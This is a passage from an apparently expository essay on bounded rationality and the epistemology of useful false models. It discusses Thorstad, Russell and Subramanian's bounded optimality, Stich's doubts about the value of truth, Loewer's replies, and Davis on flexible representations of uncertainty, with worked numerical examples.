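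Defenders of ideal standards reply that an ideal can be right even if people fall short of it. Ralph Wedgwood pictures an angel in the thinker's head who knows the thinker's whole state of mind and does all the necessary calculations. Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits should count. Small memory and over-optimism are both limits of human minds, but only the first seems to excuse some mistakes.

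Thorstad holds fixed only the thinker's cognitive architecture, meaning whatever stays constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not its current contents. It also excludes over-optimism, because the same mind could have reasoned its way to a different attitude. Russell and Subramanian similarly fix the machine and compare the programs it can run.

Even if a process is rational, it is a further question whether the beliefs it produces are rational too. On what Thorstad calls the indirect interpretation, a belief is as rational as the process that produced it. If people overestimate how common murder is because they sample their memories in the best way available to them, their overestimate is then rational. On the direct interpretation, the process and the belief are evaluated separately, so the sampling could be rational and the estimate irrational.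 Thorstad adopts the direct interpretation, which is weaker and is compatible with the view that only evidence bears on whether a belief is rational.

Neither interpretation settles what a good process should aim at. Thorstad allows for several standards, including accuracy and the promotion of value. For the agent that guesses coin tosses, these two standards can favour different models. If we fit norms to limited thinkers, we can therefore excuse a false model without recommending it for being useful. To recommend it on that ground, we must also hold that belief-forming processes should promote value.

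The philosopher Thomas Icard's work on bounded rationality allows for that stronger position. His tutorial abstract *Resource Rationality* presents the theory as a way both to assess how well agents reason and to suggest hypotheses about how their minds work. *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018) examines when it would be rational for an agent with limited computation to reason in a Bayesian way. Bayesian reasoning then has to be justified by its results and the computation it requires, whereas the classical view treats it as part of what rationality means. That justification may not always be available. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, cites Icard for the finding that non-Bayesian shortcuts can sometimes beat approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

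### Is truth worth anything apart from its uses?

Stich goes furthest. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a summary of his 1990 book, Stich (1991) imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds form beliefs so that more of them are true. He thinks most of us wouldn't find the offer especially tempting once we understood what truth is. His alternative, quoted in Kornblith's *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), is to prefer the system of mental processes most likely to achieve what its user intrinsically values. This is close to Definition 6, with the user's own values as the utility function.

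In Stich's argument, a belief is a brain state that is true or false only under some interpretation. The usual interpretation takes thoughts about water to be about H2O. Another could take them to be about either H2O or "XYZ", a substance philosophers imagine to be just like water on the surface. Each interpretation has its own truth-like property, and Stich thinks ours is special only in that we happened to inherit it. Some of the others would serve us better. For example, one matches truth except that it swaps "eight" and "nine" in beliefs about Harry's doomed flight.

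Loewer replies that this property looks better only to someone who knows about the crash. Given what Harry knows beforehand, swapping the times gives him 9.0 and believing the truth gives him 10.4. One can always define a property that beliefs have exactly when they lead to the best result, but nobody can aim at it without knowing the results in advance. Despite its title, *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) also finds Stich's argument weak. Truth can be useful even if some other property would be more useful, just as a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are faster ones.

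Loewer also shows how to measure what a true belief is worth. Suppose an agent thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true. One action yields 10 if the claim is true, another yields 8 if it is false, and each yields nothing otherwise. Without further information, the agent takes the first action and expects 6. If it can find out the truth before acting, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The truth is worth the difference, 3.2, to this agent. If finding out would reduce its payoff by more than that, the agent should act without knowing.

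This calculation is a good answer to the claim that true beliefs have no practical value, but it doesn't show that they have any other kind of value. Loewer believes they do, but he argues mainly for their practical value, so Stich's position on non-practical value is not refuted.

Another of Stich's arguments applies well to computer programs. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, a reply to critics, Stich (1991) observes that some ways of storing and processing information might work extremely well even though their internal states have no truth conditions, and so are neither true nor false. The umbrella rules are a simple example. Anyone who insisted on true beliefs would have to reject such a system, but it would be strange to reject the best program for a task because it contains nothing that could be true.

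### Does accuracy return one level up?

Someone who recommends a false model because it is useful seems to rely on at least one truth, namely that the model is useful. Miščević (1991) uses this point to argue against Stich that if good consequences follow from the truth of the judgment that truth is worthless, then truth isn't worthless.

Kornblith argues that everyone who cares about anything has to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of different actions, and that false beliefs about these tend to lead to bad choices. So whatever people's goals are, they have reason to want minds that are good at finding truths. McGrath accepts much of this but points out that the mind that best serves a person's goals could still have false beliefs about some subjects. Mistakes about oncoming cars and steep drops are dangerous, but a person might do quite well by sharing cultural leaders' opinions,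 true or not.

The objection is correct that choosing a useful model has to depend on facts about what is useful, but the program containing the model doesn't have to represent those facts. To choose between the two programs for the biased coin, a designer can run both on eleven tosses and keep the one that guesses right more often. This selects the better program about 92% of the time. That program still has a false model of the coin and no beliefs about its own usefulness. Evolution can select useful models in a similar way, without anyone having beliefs about them.

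Trial and error works only when failures are tolerable. Nobody can find out whether Harry's flight is safe by letting him take it a few times. In such cases, someone has to predict which belief would be useful, which requires a fairly accurate model of the danger.

Accuracy also matters within the program if it has to choose between models while it runs. For instance, a program with a subway map may need to represent that the map is reliable for counting stops but not for estimating walking times. A larger machine can hold more models, so its program may need more true information about when to use each one.

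### What if nobody knows the task distribution?

Definition 6 refers to the true distribution of tasks. Nobody knows that distribution for realistic agents, and nobody could search all the programs that fit on even a small computer. Because no one can apply the definition, it seems to give no guidance on what to build, let alone on which false models to allow.

Russell and Subramanian answer that designers can learn approximately optimal programs from experience. In the mail sorter, the learning algorithm would train one network for each possible running time. It assumes nothing about the form of the correct rule for reading zip codes, and looks only for the best rule the machine can run in that time. It also estimates each network's accuracy. By a standard inequality, 1,060 randomly chosen test letters are enough to estimate this to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever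 mix of handwriting the letters contain.

If each network is also within 5 percentage points of the best one with the same running time, then by Russell and Subramanian's theorem the finished program is, with high probability, within 0.15 of the optimum. The guarantee is loose, but it improves with more data. No one has to write down how likely each kind of letter is, though the designer does need to know the running times and how the deadlines are distributed. Russell and Subramanian expect research on bounded optimality to focus more on whether learning converges than on the optimal designs, whose details "may be rather arcane".

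They acknowledge that their answer has limits. The learning algorithm is outside the agent, so the algorithm's mistakes and running time don't lower the agent's score. The tasks must also keep coming from the same distribution, although an agent that learns may change which tasks it meets next. If the agent does its own learning and its program is too small, there may be no stable best program for it to converge to. The agent would instead have to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

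A standard can be useful for comparisons even when nobody can calculate what would meet it perfectly. For example, we can compare two chess programs by having them play a match, even though no one knows the best possible program. Loewer's distinction between subjective and objective value also helps here. A designer who chooses the program that looks best on good evidence has acted rationally, even if another program would have scored higher.

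The case for false models in particular is weaker when the designer doesn't know what tasks the agent will face. If a deity deceived Harry because it wrongly thought his plane was doomed, he would be worse off. An accurate model depends less on the designer's guesses about the tasks, as long as the agent can store it and has time to use it.

### Tasks that nobody planned for

Davis raises the related problem that an agent may face many different tasks without knowing in advance which ones or when, and can't have a separately optimised solution for each. It therefore needs ways of representing its uncertainty that it can adapt to new tasks. A false number that happens to produce the right choice in one task is a poor basis for choices in others.

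Davis uses the example of predicting where a shopper in a mall will walk next. A common model assumes that the shopper has a goal and takes the shortest route to it, apart from occasional steps in random directions. Suppose the shopper is equally likely to be heading for a shop on the left or a shop on the right, and one step in five is in a direction chosen at random from four. A shopper heading for the left-hand shop then steps left 85% of the time, and a shopper heading for the right-hand shop steps left 5% of the time. After seeing one step to the left, an observer using this model concludes that there is a 94% probability that the shopper is heading for the left-hand shop.

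The rule that people keep walking the way they are going also predicts another step to the left, and it takes much less computation. But it doesn't help with guessing what the shopper wants to buy, or which way they will go if the corridor is blocked. The model with goals can be used for all of these tasks.

That model is surely false too, since real shoppers don't choose a random direction at one step in five. It is flexible because it represents the goal, the route and the random steps separately, so an agent can revise one and keep the others. The need for flexibility is therefore a better argument against models that suit only one decision than against false models in general.

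A flexible agent should not necessarily get as close as it can to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Davis points out that for many common problems of statistical inference, even an approximate answer can take too much computation. How an agent represents its uncertainty also affects which calculations it can do quickly, so Davis recommends choosing the representation together with the procedure that uses it.

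Definition 6 can accommodate some of this, because a designer who expects surprises can include a wide range of unusual tasks in the distribution, and V will then reward flexibility. The value of flexibility depends on how common the surprises are. Suppose a specialised program scores 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.2 on unfamiliar ones, while a flexible program on the same machine scores 0.8 on both. The flexible program is better only if more than one task in seven is unfamiliar. A designer who underestimates that proportion may wrongly choose the specialised program and discover the mistake only once the agent is in use.
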